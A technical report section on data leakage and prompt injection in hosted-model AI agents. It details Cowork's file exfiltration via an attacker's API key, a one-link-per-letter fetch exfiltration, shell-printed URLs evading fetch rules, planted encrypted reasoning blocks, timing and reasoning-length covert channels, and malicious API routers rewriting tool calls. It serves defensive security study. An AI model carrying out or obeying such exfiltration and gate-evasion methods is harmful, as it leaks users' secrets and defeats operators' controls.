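These thresholds make more sense for long documents than for cryptographic keys. At 1 bit per second, the whole signing key leaks in just over four minutes, and at the auditing threshold it leaks in about 43 minutes. A terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years to leak at 1 bit per second and about 2,500 years at 100 bits per second.

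Some security policies let a program release its user's data through legitimate requests. Gligor argues that under such a policy, it is meaningless to ask how the program might also release data covertly. The same reasoning applies to leaks to the provider under action-only mediation, because the provider already receives the key in plain text over the open model connection. Counting the bits that the agent's choice of web pages could leak is therefore useful only for others who can observe the agent's actions.

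Covert channels can also carry instructions inward. In one of Gligor's examples, hidden code in a payments program receives signals from a user who has no authority over payments, and the program prints cheques that it shouldn't. One incoming bit would be enough to activate a hidden trigger in an agent.

### A refusal is also information

In one of Lampson's examples, refusals already carried the message. Some operating systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another is reading it. A service with permission only to read can therefore signal by opening and closing a file. An outside program receives each bit by trying to write to the file and seeing whether the system refuses.

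*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a similar problem in agents. Suppose a planted instruction tells an agent to read the file where Linux stores users' password hashes, and the gate refuses. If the error is "permission denied" rather than "file not found", it reveals that the file exists, and the agent can email that fact to the attacker. No part of the file entered the conversation, so a system that tracks labels on data, such as FIDES, has nothing to track.

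A single refusal reveals very little, but an agent that tries many files or records can map which ones exist and which are protected. It can also disguise the result, for example by using a calculator tool to turn the refusal into a number before sending it.

Chinaei's defence, ARM, keeps a graph of the session's tool calls, including refused ones. It links each refusal to the next tool call, and a rule can then block a sensitive call that has such a link. Nobody can observe whether a refusal influenced the model, so ARM treats the next call as influenced and will sometimes flag innocent calls. ARM blocked the attacks in all three test scenarios, while a simpler tracker missed them all. Three scenarios are too few to show how much ordinary work the rule would interrupt. An agent might also get round the rule by making a harmless call straight after the refusal, unless data from that call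 connects it to the later leak.

ARM acts at the tool boundary and doesn't cover the inference call. The harness normally reports a refusal to the model, as KAIROS does, and with a hosted model that report goes to the provider. A gate could return the same error for missing and forbidden files, which would stop the one-bit leak in Chinaei's example, but the agent would then have more trouble working out what went wrong.

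Refusals can also leak information directly to outsiders. In one of Dongol's examples, an injected instruction makes the agent try to fetch a permitted address if a secret bit is 0 and a forbidden address if it is 1. The attacker runs the permitted site and can tell the bit from whether a request arrives, even though the gate decides correctly in both cases.

### What recent proofs about agents assume

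Since noninterference is too strict for useful agents, Dongol proves a weaker property called relative security. It compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker who can tell any two secrets apart through it could also tell them apart through the reference agent, possibly with different input. Under this definition, an injection that makes the calendar assistant send the calendar is acceptable, because a genuine meeting request would have had the same result, but one that makes it send a password reset code is not.

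The main theorem is that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if, as soon as it first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection makes only one call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. Dongol checked the proof with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

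Relative security does not limit how many bits leak. Suppose the reference agent tells an attacker whether one guess at a secret is right. For any two secrets, some guess gets a different answer for each, so an injection that reveals the entire secret still counts as relatively secure. Dongol points this out and offers a stricter version that rejects such an injection.

The theorems also depend on seven assumptions about the system the agent runs in, and provider-side functions can break each of them.

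| Assumption | What it requires | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted interpreter runs the plan, and the model can't skip or change steps | The provider runs the agent loop and does not follow the plan |
| Complete mediation | The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor | The provider runs a web search for the model |
| Mediated reads | Untrusted text enters the conversation only after the monitor allows the read | The model receives search results before the harness learns of the search |
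| Silent denials | The attacker sees no effect of a refusal | The next inference call includes the refusal |
| Limited observation | The attacker sees neither the monitor's state nor the agent's internal steps, nor, in the main theorem, their timing | The provider's servers receive many of these steps and can time them |
| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted text | The provider's memory carries text into later sessions |
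| Trusted channels | The attacker can't write to the sources of trusted inputs | The plan trusts stored notes that outside text helped to write |

The assumptions of silent denials and limited observation fail only if the attacker is the provider or can see what the provider sees. The other assumptions can fail even when the provider is honest. For instance, a web search during an inference call can bring a stranger's instructions into the conversation before the monitor has withdrawn any tools. Dongol states that the assumptions fail when an agent retrieves memories across sessions or uses a browser that the monitor doesn't control.

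These theorems don't cover the coding agent in the login example. Dongol's agents follow a plan fixed before they read anything untrusted, but Codex and Claude Code let the model choose each step as it goes, so there is no reference agent to compare them with.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) covers agents that choose their own steps. The user and the agent's supplier agree on a formal contract, such as a spending limit. With every tool call, the agent must supply a proof that the call keeps to the contract under any behaviour the tool's model allows. A program called the Airlock checks the proof before running the call. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract then holds at every moment, even if the agent is hostile.

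Their full guarantee also depends on seven assumptions. The proof checker must be sound, the Airlock must run as specified, and its automatic control step must start the contract correctly and keep it in force. The tool descriptions must cover everything the tools can do. The Airlock's records must match the world, and a state that satisfies the contract must actually be safe. Finally, the agent must be isolated so that it can change the world only through the Airlock.

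Ciliberto and colleagues suggest isolating the agent in a sandbox whose only network route is to the model provider, if the contract allows it. But they define the agent as the model, the code that drives it and any process that either starts. When the model is hosted, some of those processes run on the provider's servers, outside the sandbox. If one of them sends a search query or saves a file, the agent has acted on the world without going through the Airlock, and the isolation assumption is false.

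Confidentiality can fail even without such tools. Suppose the contract forbids any disclosure of the signing key, and the Airlock records only disclosures made through tools. The agent reads the key, and the next inference call sends it to the provider. The record still shows no disclosures, so it satisfies the contract even though the key has been disclosed. Ciliberto and colleagues show that when an action outside the gate changes the world without changing the record, a fuller description of the tools cannot repair the proof. If the record included inference calls, the first call containing the key would breach the contract.

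Their own example avoids this problem. An agent arranging a trip has to send a passport to a consulate. The passport stays in the Airlock, which sends it when the agent asks. The agent never receives the passport's contents, so an inference call can't reveal them. The same arrangement would protect the signing key, but not the source code. The agent could also still signal through its choices. If 32 hotels satisfy the contract, the choice of hotel can carry five bits to anyone who sees the booking.

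Ciliberto and colleagues leave it to the parties to decide whether the provider is an intended recipient of what the agent reads. If it isn't, they suggest running the model on a machine with the required access controls or in a confidential computing environment, where hardware protects a running program from the machine's operator.

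## Uploads and provider-run tools behind the provider's address

Programs use Anthropic's models through its API, which handles inference calls, file storage and web searches at one address. Each request carries a credential, such as an API key, that identifies the account making it. An operator can therefore permit all requests to the address, only those from a particular account, or only those for a particular function, such as inference.

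The choice matters when a planted script in the sandbox makes its own requests. The table shows how each rule would treat five requests to Anthropic's address.

| Request | Permit the address | Permit only the user's account | Permit only inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference call on the user's account | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| File upload to the user's account | Passes | Passes | Refused |
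| File upload to an attacker's account | Passes | Refused | Refused |
| Inference call on an attacker's account | Passes | Refused | Passes |
| Inference call on the user's account that asks for a web page | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The fourth request could leak at least a little information, because the attacker's bill would show how many tokens it used. The fifth gets past all three rules combined, although it makes the provider's servers contact an outside site. The two narrower rules also need a gate that can decrypt traffic, because an encrypted connection reveals the address but not the account or the function.

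### The Cowork leak

In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor disclosed a way to steal files from Cowork (Willison, 2026). At the time, Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's API. Anthropic published its own account in May.

The attack started from a malicious file in the folder that the user had shared with Cowork. The file contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's file store with the attacker's key. Every part of the sandbox worked as designed, including the proxy, which let the upload through because the destination was on the allowlist. The attacker could then collect the files from their account.

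Claude leaked the files by uploading them in a request separate from its inference calls, though both went to the same address. The upload was an action like any other, so a gate could have blocked it without stopping the agent. Anthropic already had whatever Claude had read, but the upload gave the files to another Anthropic customer.

After this leak, Anthropic stopped thinking of the allowlist as a filter on destinations and began to describe each entry as a capability grant.

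Willison collects several other cases in which companies trusted an address and granted more access than they intended. The email assistant Superhuman could load images from Google's document address, which also hosts Google Forms. A Google Form can store data sent in an ordinary request to load a page, so an email containing injected instructions got the assistant to send the contents of dozens of sensitive messages to an attacker's form. The default allowlist for Google's coding tool Antigravity included a public service where anyone can set up a page and record the requests it receives. Salesforce still trusted an address whose registration had lapsed, and researchers registered it themselves.

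OpenAI's *Agent internet access* advises people who run Codex in the cloud to allow only the domains and request methods they need. Blocking the methods meant for sending data would have stopped the Cowork upload, but not a leak like the one in the Superhuman case, which went through a form that accepts data in a page request.

Anthropic draws two further lessons that its account supports less well. One is to be wary of custom-built components, since its allowlist proxy failed while the standard isolation software worked. But the proxy applied its rule correctly, and a well-tested proxy with the same list would have allowed the same upload. Anthropic also argues that defences in the model could not have helped, because there was nothing unusual to catch. That is true of the case where an employee pasted in a malicious prompt, since the instruction came from the user. But in Cowork the instruction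 came from a file, and training against prompt injection is supposed to help a model resist that kind of attack.

### The repair, and where it had to sit

Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to its API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests using a key that arrived in a file. With this fix, access depends on the account a request uses rather than the address it goes to. The proxy also blocks headers (labelled lines sent with a web request) that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere.

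The token check alone would still allow the last request in the table. Anthropic doesn't describe the attack it had in mind, but a planted script that obtained the session's own token could make a new inference call, turn on page fetching and request an address on the attacker's site with stolen data in it. Anthropic's servers would then send the data to that site when they fetched the page.

Anthropic doesn't name the headers it blocks either. According to Willison, developers had to send a special header to use Anthropic's web fetch tool when it launched in September 2025. Anthropic's *Tool reference* now lists no required header for web fetch, though the connector for outside MCP servers still needs one. A proxy that checked only for the original header would miss a web fetch request today, so it would have to inspect the list of tools inside the request.

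The check had to run on the user's side because Anthropic's servers could not distinguish the theft from normal use. They received a file and a valid key, as with any customer's upload, and nothing in the request showed that the file came from someone else's virtual machine. A proxy inside that machine can compare the key with the token issued for the session.

This reasoning rules out a check on Anthropic's servers but still allows one on the host. A host proxy that decrypts traffic, like the one in KAIROS, could make the same comparison, and an agent with administrator rights inside the virtual machine could not tamper with it. Anthropic has since taken a similar approach for Cowork sessions in the cloud, which are now the default. Its *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a mandatory proxy outside the sandbox, which the sandbox cannot reconfigure or bypass.

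Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* explains how a company can also give Anthropic's servers the information they lack. The company's network proxy decrypts each request to Anthropic and adds a header listing the permitted organisations. Anthropic then refuses requests from any other organisation, including those made with API keys. If Cowork's traffic had gone through such a proxy, an upload with an outsider's key should have failed.

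Anthropic tells administrators to overwrite any existing copy of the header. Otherwise a program in the sandbox could presumably supply its own list. The feature is available to Enterprise customers and organisations with developer accounts, so it doesn't help someone using Cowork at home. It also restricts accounts rather than functions, so any permitted organisation can still receive uploads.

### Following one provider-run fetch

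Provider-run tools bypass all of these local checks. Anthropic's servers can search the web, fetch pages, execute code and connect to MCP servers, and OpenAI offers equivalent tools.

Suppose the login code in the earlier example has a comment that links to the documentation for its cookie library, and the developer's harness has switched on Anthropic's web fetch tool. Anthropic's *Server tools* and *Web fetch tool* describe what happens next.

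1. The harness makes an inference call. It contains the conversation so far, including the source file with the link, and a list of available tools.
2. The model requests the page. Anthropic's API carries out this request itself and does not wait for the harness.
3. Anthropic's servers download the page and add its text to the model's context. If the harness is receiving the reply as the model writes it, the stream pauses during the download.
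4. The model continues with the page in its context. The harness receives a reply that contains the request, the page's text and the model's answer.

The local gates handle only an inference call, as with a provider-run search. Even a proxy that decrypted the completed reply would reveal the page's address only after Anthropic had visited the page.

An exception occurs when the model requests a provider-run tool and a local tool together. Anthropic then waits for the harness to return the local tool's result before running the provider-run tool. During this pause, the harness can read the requested address and abandon the turn if its rules disallow the address. An operator can't rely on the pause as a control, because it occurs only when the model requests both kinds of tool together.

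Where a fetch runs also depends on the product. In the version of Claude Desktop for companies with their own model provider, Cowork fetches pages on the user's device and checks each fetch, including any redirect, against the allowlist. On Anthropic's ordinary business plans, Cowork fetches pages on Anthropic's servers and the customer's network permissions don't apply, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. But according to Anthropic's architecture overview, fetches in local sessions run on the device, under the customer's network settings. An administrator who depends on those settings would have to test which description is right.

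### How data can leave through these tools

Fetching a web address can send data as well as retrieve it. Anthropic warns that web fetch creates a risk of leaks when Claude handles sensitive data alongside untrusted input. To reduce the risk, Anthropic forbids Claude to fetch addresses it has composed. As of June 2026, Claude could fetch an address only if it had already appeared in a user's message, a local tool's result, or an earlier search or fetch.

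This rule blocks the simplest attack, in which a planted instruction tells Claude to append a secret to an address and visit it. But it seems that an agent with a local shell could get around the rule as written by running a command that prints an attacker's address with the signing key on the end. The local gate would record a harmless command that used no network, and the address would now be in the result of a local tool. Anthropic's limit of 250 characters per address leaves plenty of room for a 64-character key.

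Ayush Paul found another way around the rule in the ordinary Claude chat app, as Willison described in July 2026. At the time, the rule allowed Claude to follow links in pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a fake authentication step that told Claude to spell out the user's name by following one link per letter. Claude never composed an address, but its choice of links revealed the user's name, home city and employer.

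This is the same channel as the choice between permitted documentation pages, except that the provider makes the requests. Choosing among 26 links conveys about 4.7 bits per fetch. A site with a link for each of the 16 hexadecimal digits could collect the signing key in 64 fetches. Anthropic had already found the flaw internally and fixed it by stopping web fetch from following links in fetched pages.

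The model writes web search queries freely, so it can put data in them without any such trick. The query goes to the search service, which may be separate from the model provider or operate under different terms. Microsoft cautions that its Data Protection Addendum does not cover data that its web search tool sends to Bing. An attacker wouldn't normally see the query, so this is mainly a disclosure to another company.

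Hosted code execution has the same allowlist problem, but in a sandbox on the provider's side. OpenAI tells developers to permit only domains that attackers cannot use to receive data. That is the right test, but the Google Forms case shows how hard it is to apply. An organisation can set a maximum list, and OpenAI rejects any request that goes beyond it.

The defaults differ even within one company. OpenAI's Codex in the cloud has internet access off by default after its set-up scripts finish, but sandboxes in OpenAI's service for building agents have outbound access unless a template policy restricts it. An operator who moved an agent from Codex to that service could give it outbound access unintentionally.

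A connector links the model to an MCP server that a third party may run. OpenAI warns that a malicious server can extract anything that enters the model's context. The server can do this without breaking into the sandbox. It can describe its tool in a way that encourages the model to include the configuration file in a request, which the provider then delivers. Developers can require approval for these calls, though OpenAI's example of a search through its own documentation turns approval off.

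### Switching the tools off or narrowing them

The surest control is to leave the tool off the list that the harness sends with its inference calls. OpenAI's *Web search* explains that in its agent service, search stays off unless the developer lists it, even if the prompt asks for a search. This protects against an injected instruction, which can change what the model asks for but not the list. It would not protect against a script that can make its own inference calls. A proxy that decrypts inference calls could remove provider-run tools from the list, which is one of the simpler jobs for a gateway on the model connection.

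Administrators of Cowork's business plans can turn off web search for everyone. In Claude Desktop with another model provider, they can replace the provider's search with one that runs in the desktop app. Anthropic notes that this replacement also runs outside the sandbox and isn't restricted by its allowlist, although the customer's own firewall can now block the search service. To keep queries away from an outside search company, the administrator must supply a search server inside the customer's network. The model provider still receives all the queries because its model writes them.

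Installing a plugin can also grant network access outside the same allowlist. A plugin can add a command-line tool to Cowork's sandbox, and that tool can reach any address the plugin declares, even if the administrator's allowlist is empty.

Limiting a tool to certain domains is less drastic than removing it. Developers can give a list of permitted sites to Anthropic's and OpenAI's search tools and to Anthropic's fetch tool. The list controls which sites a fetch can send a request to. It also restricts the results of a search, but the query still goes to the search service. Anthropic matches fetches by domain only, so a developer can't permit one project on a large code-hosting site without permitting the whole site, including any pages an attacker has put there.

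Anthropic also lets developers limit the number of fetches, but the limit is off by default and applies to each request separately. With a limit of five fetches per request, Paul's method could still have extracted the signing key in 13 requests, and an agent makes dozens of requests while fixing a bug.

OpenAI also lets developers restrict search to saved copies of web pages. The site's owner then receives no request, so the agent can't signal anything to the owner through its choice of page. OpenAI cautions that the older preview version of the tool ignores this setting and uses the live internet. Anthropic's fetch tool also keeps saved copies, but developers shouldn't rely on them for secrecy, because they are only meant to improve speed and Anthropic may change how the tool keeps them at any time.

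The provider's records can help with an investigation afterwards. OpenAI can return the full list of addresses consulted during a search, which is often longer than the list cited in the answer. Claude Desktop can send a record of each search to the company's monitoring system, but the record includes the query's text only if the administrator asks for it.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI combines several of these restrictions in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that it launched for organisations in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the restrictions as deterministic, meaning they don't depend on the model recognising an attack. Browsing uses only saved pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network.

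Lockdown Mode also turns off deep research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files, and prevents code written in its Canvas editor from using the network. Those are large losses for anyone who wants an agent, and OpenAI says most users don't need the mode. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, injected instructions can still arrive in a saved page or an uploaded file and distort an answer, and data may still leak through apps that remain enabled or through undiscovered techniques.

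Apps are the main exception. In organisation-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode does not switch them all off, and administrators choose which apps and actions to keep. OpenAI advises them not to allow actions that change something, even in a trusted app, unless they can confirm that an attacker can't see the effect. Read-only actions are less likely to leak data themselves, but they can supply sensitive data that leaks by another route.

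The mode restricts ChatGPT's contact with third parties but does not change the user's exchange with OpenAI, including memory, file uploads and whether OpenAI may train on the conversations. OpenAI enforces the mode on its own servers, so the customer has to trust OpenAI to apply the restrictions. The mode does not affect network access in Codex, so a developer using Codex to fix the login bug would have to limit that access separately.

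## What the provider and others on the path can see, keep and alter

Hempel and colleagues assume that the model provider does not collude with an attacker. A provider that meets this condition could still keep the login service's signing key for a month or hand it to a court. The assumption also does not cover strangers who watch the encrypted traffic, or companies between the harness and the provider that can rewrite the model's replies.

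### How long the provider keeps a conversation

How long the provider keeps a copy of what the agent reads depends on the customer's contract, the model and the features in use.

By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days in logs used to detect abuse. Its Responses API also stores each response for at least 30 days unless the request turns storage off. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, but its *API and data retention* says it doesn't retain conversations by default, except with certain models. A cautious customer would plan for 30 days of retention. Neither company trains models on this data without the customer's permission, so a later model is unlikely to learn the key.

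Businesses can apply for zero data retention, under which the provider stores no prompts or replies once it has answered a request. Some functions can't work without storage, and they keep data even for these customers:

| Function | OpenAI keeps the data | Anthropic keeps the data |
|---|---|---|
| File storage | Until the customer deletes it or it expires | Until the customer deletes it or it expires |
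| Hosted agent sessions | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
| Batch jobs | Until the customer deletes them | 29 days |
| Hosted code execution | Until the container expires | Up to 30 days |

Anthropic doesn't stop zero-retention customers from using these functions. If a harness turns on hosted code execution, that function's rules apply to the data, and nobody gets a warning. Customers with Anthropic's arrangement for health data get an error message instead, which is safer.

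Both companies also make exceptions for suspected misuse. Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag it. OpenAI can notify a customer in writing that, for certain models, it will keep flagged content and let staff review it.

Retention can be much longer under company subscriptions. Anthropic's Compliance API gives organisations access to records of how their staff use Claude. Those records keep transcripts of Claude Code and Cowork sessions for six years by default, even if the session ran on an employee's own machine. Local sessions with zero retention are exempt.

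Providers may set stricter retention terms for their strongest models. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 9, 2026, the company keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for 30 days to support its safety work. A zero-retention customer must accept 30-day retention for a workspace before using these models, unless Anthropic authorises an exception.

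OpenAI is trying to avoid that trade-off, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious misuse becomes visible only across several interactions, while the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers look at each interaction separately. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. Customers must provide storage that they control. But OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers. If it does, it keeps their content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and staff may read those logs only if the law requires it.

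A promise to delete data after 30 days gives much weaker protection than not storing it, because both companies will also keep data for longer if the law requires it. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. API customers with zero retention were unaffected, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended that September, but it had to keep those it had already saved. The court later ordered it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations.

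The developer can make any stored copy of the signing key useless by replacing the key after the agent has finished, but has no similar remedy for stored copies of the source code.

### What can carry over between sessions

Operators often separate sessions so that a client's data or a planted instruction in one session can't reach another. Dongol's proofs assume this separation works, but some functions that store data at the provider can undermine it.

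File stores and saved conversations are the most direct ways to carry information between sessions. One session can upload a file containing a secret or an instruction, and any later session with access to the same store can read it. The gate in the sandbox may not detect the transfer, because both requests go to the provider's address. A hosted container can also carry information between sessions for as long as it exists.

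The word "memory" covers products with very different risks. ChatGPT keeps its memory on OpenAI's servers, but Anthropic's memory tool for developers stores its notes on the customer's side. An operator can inspect those notes, or give each session its own set.

A prompt cache stores the many intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a prompt, so the provider can reuse them if another request begins with the same text. OpenAI may keep these numbers in encrypted form for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model, and Anthropic holds them in memory for a limited period. Both companies allow this under zero retention. A cache can't bring new text into a session, because the provider uses it only when the request already contains that text.

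A cached prompt gets a faster answer, so response times can reveal what someone else has sent. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes work by Zheng and colleagues in which an attacker who shared a server with other customers guessed at their prompts and timed the responses. A fast answer suggested a correct guess. An attacker might be able to find out this way which of ten standard documents a competitor has uploaded, but would have no realistic chance of guessing a random 256-bit key.

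Two sessions under one account could use the same effect to pass messages. One would send a long, agreed text to signal a 1, or withhold it to signal a 0. The other would then send the same text and time the reply to tell whether the text was already cached. This test itself puts the text in the cache, so the pair would need a fresh text for every bit. Providers can prevent this between customers by giving each one a separate cache, but two sessions of the same customer would still share one.

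### Reasoning that customers store but cannot read

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. Providers hide the full text, partly to stop competitors from training on it, but the model needs it to continue after a tool call. If the provider stores nothing between calls, the customer's harness has to carry the reasoning back and forth, which is why Codex handles encrypted blocks that it can't read. A customer with zero retention therefore stores text about their own work that only the provider can decrypt.

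The cryptographer Matthew Green tested the scheme over a weekend and described the results in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers rejected any block he had altered, but accepted an unaltered block in a different session, and even in a different customer's account. In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number. Green moved the encrypted block to a session on another account, and the model there produced the same number unprompted.

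Green concluded that each provider probably encrypted every customer's reasoning with a single key. If so, the secrecy of zero-retention customers' stored blocks depended on the same key as everyone else's. However, Green couldn't get a model to reveal reasoning it had been told to withhold, and neither company treated the report as a serious vulnerability.

In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues showed in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that a model's hidden reasoning could be recovered. They moved blocks containing the reasoning from a provider's strong model to a weaker model from the same provider, which had poorer defences and could be made to copy out the hidden text. They tested this on 120 programming problems for each model, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Between 82% and 89% of the recovered texts were within 5% of the original's length.

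The leak affected customers as well as providers. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks from published agent transcripts and found 182 credentials, including 62 API keys and 33 passwords. Some of the secrets appeared nowhere in the visible transcript, so the people who published it could not have found and removed them. The text matching in KAIROS would have the same problem if an agent committed its own transcript to a public repository, because the monitor could not find the signing key inside an encrypted block.

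A block can also carry instructions to the model. Panfilov and colleagues planted a block containing an instruction to send copies of the user's files to an outside address. When they continued the session with an unrelated request, the model treated the instruction as its own earlier reasoning and wrote a script that would have leaked the files. The visible conversation contained no trace of the instruction, so a human or program reviewing it could not have caught the instruction there. A gate on network requests could still stop the script when it ran.

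All three providers have since changed how they check blocks, for example by tying each block to the conversation and model that produced it, and the attacks no longer work. An operator can also refuse to resume other people's sessions and strip the blocks from any transcript before sharing it.

Green also found that the amount of reasoning can leak a secret, which better encryption does not fix. Green gave a model a secret byte and told it never to reveal the value. Green then asked for an easy calculation if a given bit was 0 and a hard one if it was 1, with the same visible answer either way. The hard calculation produced a longer reasoning block and took more time. Ten trials for each of the eight bits showed a clear difference between the ones and the zeros. Anyone who can question an agent and time its answers could try this, and so could someone who sees only the token counts on the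 bill.

### What a network observer can infer

Others on the network, such as an internet provider or another user of the same Wi-Fi, can't decrypt an inference call, but they can measure the size and timing of its messages. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides a message's content but leaves its length almost unchanged. Model providers usually send a reply in small pieces as the model writes it, so an observer gets a long series of sizes and times.

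McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested whether such a series reveals the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one to 28 models 100 times. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the sizes and times alone, and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

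Each classifier's score combines the share of target conversations it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Google's and Amazon's models leaked less, and scores for them were between 71% and 84%.

In practice, an observer would be looking for a rare topic in mostly ordinary traffic. McDonald and Bar Or estimated the results with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each target conversation on that topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find between 5% and 20% of the targets without any false alarms. But for four of the models, the share of correct alarms drops from 100% to 10.5% if the observer tries to find half of the targets instead of a fifth. One false alarm among about 2,300 test conversations would cause this drop, so the test was too small to establish the rate of such rare false alarms.

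OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced fixes between August and October 2025, while some other providers declined or didn't respond. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each piece of a reply. On one model hosted by Microsoft, this reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think this probably defeats current techniques in practice, though not necessarily better ones. Sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most models, but lowered the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini only from 98.2% to 94.8%.

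These experiments used single questions. A coding agent's many calls give an observer more to measure, but source code and test results may be harder to classify than a question on one topic. A harness can reduce the leak by requesting each reply in one piece, so that only its total length and timing remain visible. A hostile model could still signal to an accomplice on the network by varying the length of its replies. A gate on actions would not limit this signal, because the model can send it without taking any action.

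### Routers that can rewrite replies

The model's replies determine what the agent attempts next, so the customer also needs to know that the replies are genuine. When a harness connects directly to the provider, TLS ensures that a reply came from the provider's servers and that nobody changed it on the way.

Many developers connect through an API router, a service that forwards requests to one or more providers. Routers let customers reach many models with one key, switch to another model when one fails, pay less, or get access from countries that a provider doesn't serve. The harness has a TLS connection to the router, and the router has a separate one to the provider, so the router holds the whole conversation in plain text and can change it.

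*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often routers abuse their position between an agent and its model. The researchers bought access to 28 paid routers and collected 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes how they ran a coding agent through each router in a sandbox, carried out every tool call that came back, and recorded the effects. They also planted credentials in the traffic to see whether anyone would use them.

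Nine routers, one of them paid, replaced commands or software packages with malicious ones. Seventeen routers used a planted Amazon cloud credential, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose key had passed through it. Two of the nine hid their behaviour. One acted only after 50 requests, and the other only when an agent was running without human approval on a software project written in Rust or Go. A customer who tests a router with a few dozen requests could therefore miss these attacks.

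These figures describe cheap routers, mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. The researchers did not examine the services that large companies use. But a reputable router can pass requests to a less reputable one, and the customer can identify only the first in the chain. To see how this happens, Liu and colleagues set up badly secured routers as decoys. Other operators began sending traffic through them, which exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran tool calls without asking anyone for approval.

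### What an action gate can do about a forged reply

A client that can't verify where a reply came from has to treat every tool call as possibly forged. A forged call looks exactly like a real one, so only the client's action gate can limit the damage. Liu and colleagues tested a gate that blocks downloads from unlisted addresses and installation of unlisted packages. In the main test, it blocked every malicious command and 1% of the harmless ones. When an attacker knew about the gate and placed the malicious code at a permitted address, it blocked none of the malicious commands.

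A second measure, scoring each tool call for suspicious features, caught 89% of the plain attacks but only about half of those designed to be less conspicuous, and it wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. A third measure, logging all requests and replies, helps an investigator find out later which sessions a bad router handled, but it doesn't stop attacks.

A gate is weakest when the forged action is one the agent must be allowed to take. In the login example, the agent has to edit the login code. If a router changes that edit so the service accepts expired cookies, the gate records a permitted write to a permitted file. The tests can also pass unless one checks for expired cookies.

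Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, tested an attack in which a router alters one field of the model's reply and has the same model rewrite the surrounding text to match. On 60 bug fixes to the web framework Django, the altered code failed a hidden security test 69% of the time, compared with 10.5% for code from unaltered replies. On a set of shorter programming problems, 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the public tests contained the planted weakness.

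Defences against prompt injection help only partly, because they protect the model from bad input, but the router changes the model's output. Luo and colleagues found that CaMeL, which stops nearly all injections on AgentDojo, reduced the success rate of their router attack on the same benchmark only from 74.6% to 50.1%. A router can presumably change CaMeL's plan before it reaches the interpreter.

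### Proving where a reply came from

Liu and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both conclude that the provider should sign its replies, much as mail servers sign email. Luo and colleagues built a version called sign-c. For each reply, the provider's side signs the value

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(*κ*(*q*)), *H*(*κ*(*c*))⟩,

where *s* identifies the session, *t* is the turn, *q* is the request and *c* contains the tool calls. The function *κ* puts these into a standard form, so that harmless changes such as extra spaces don't matter, and *H* is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does. A small program beside the harness computes the same value from what it received and refuses the tool calls if the two don't match. Including the session and turn prevents a router from reusing an old signed reply. The program must also know in advance that the provider signs its replies, or a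 router could simply remove the signature.

In tests, sign-c rejected every altered reply and no genuine ones, and it increased response time by less than 0.02%. The signature covers only the tool calls, so a router could still change the text that the agent shows its user. An optional layer encrypts the conversation so that the router can't read it. Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls. Customers can't add this protection on their own. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, a related proposal, argues that any workable defence must also suit the interests of routers and providers.

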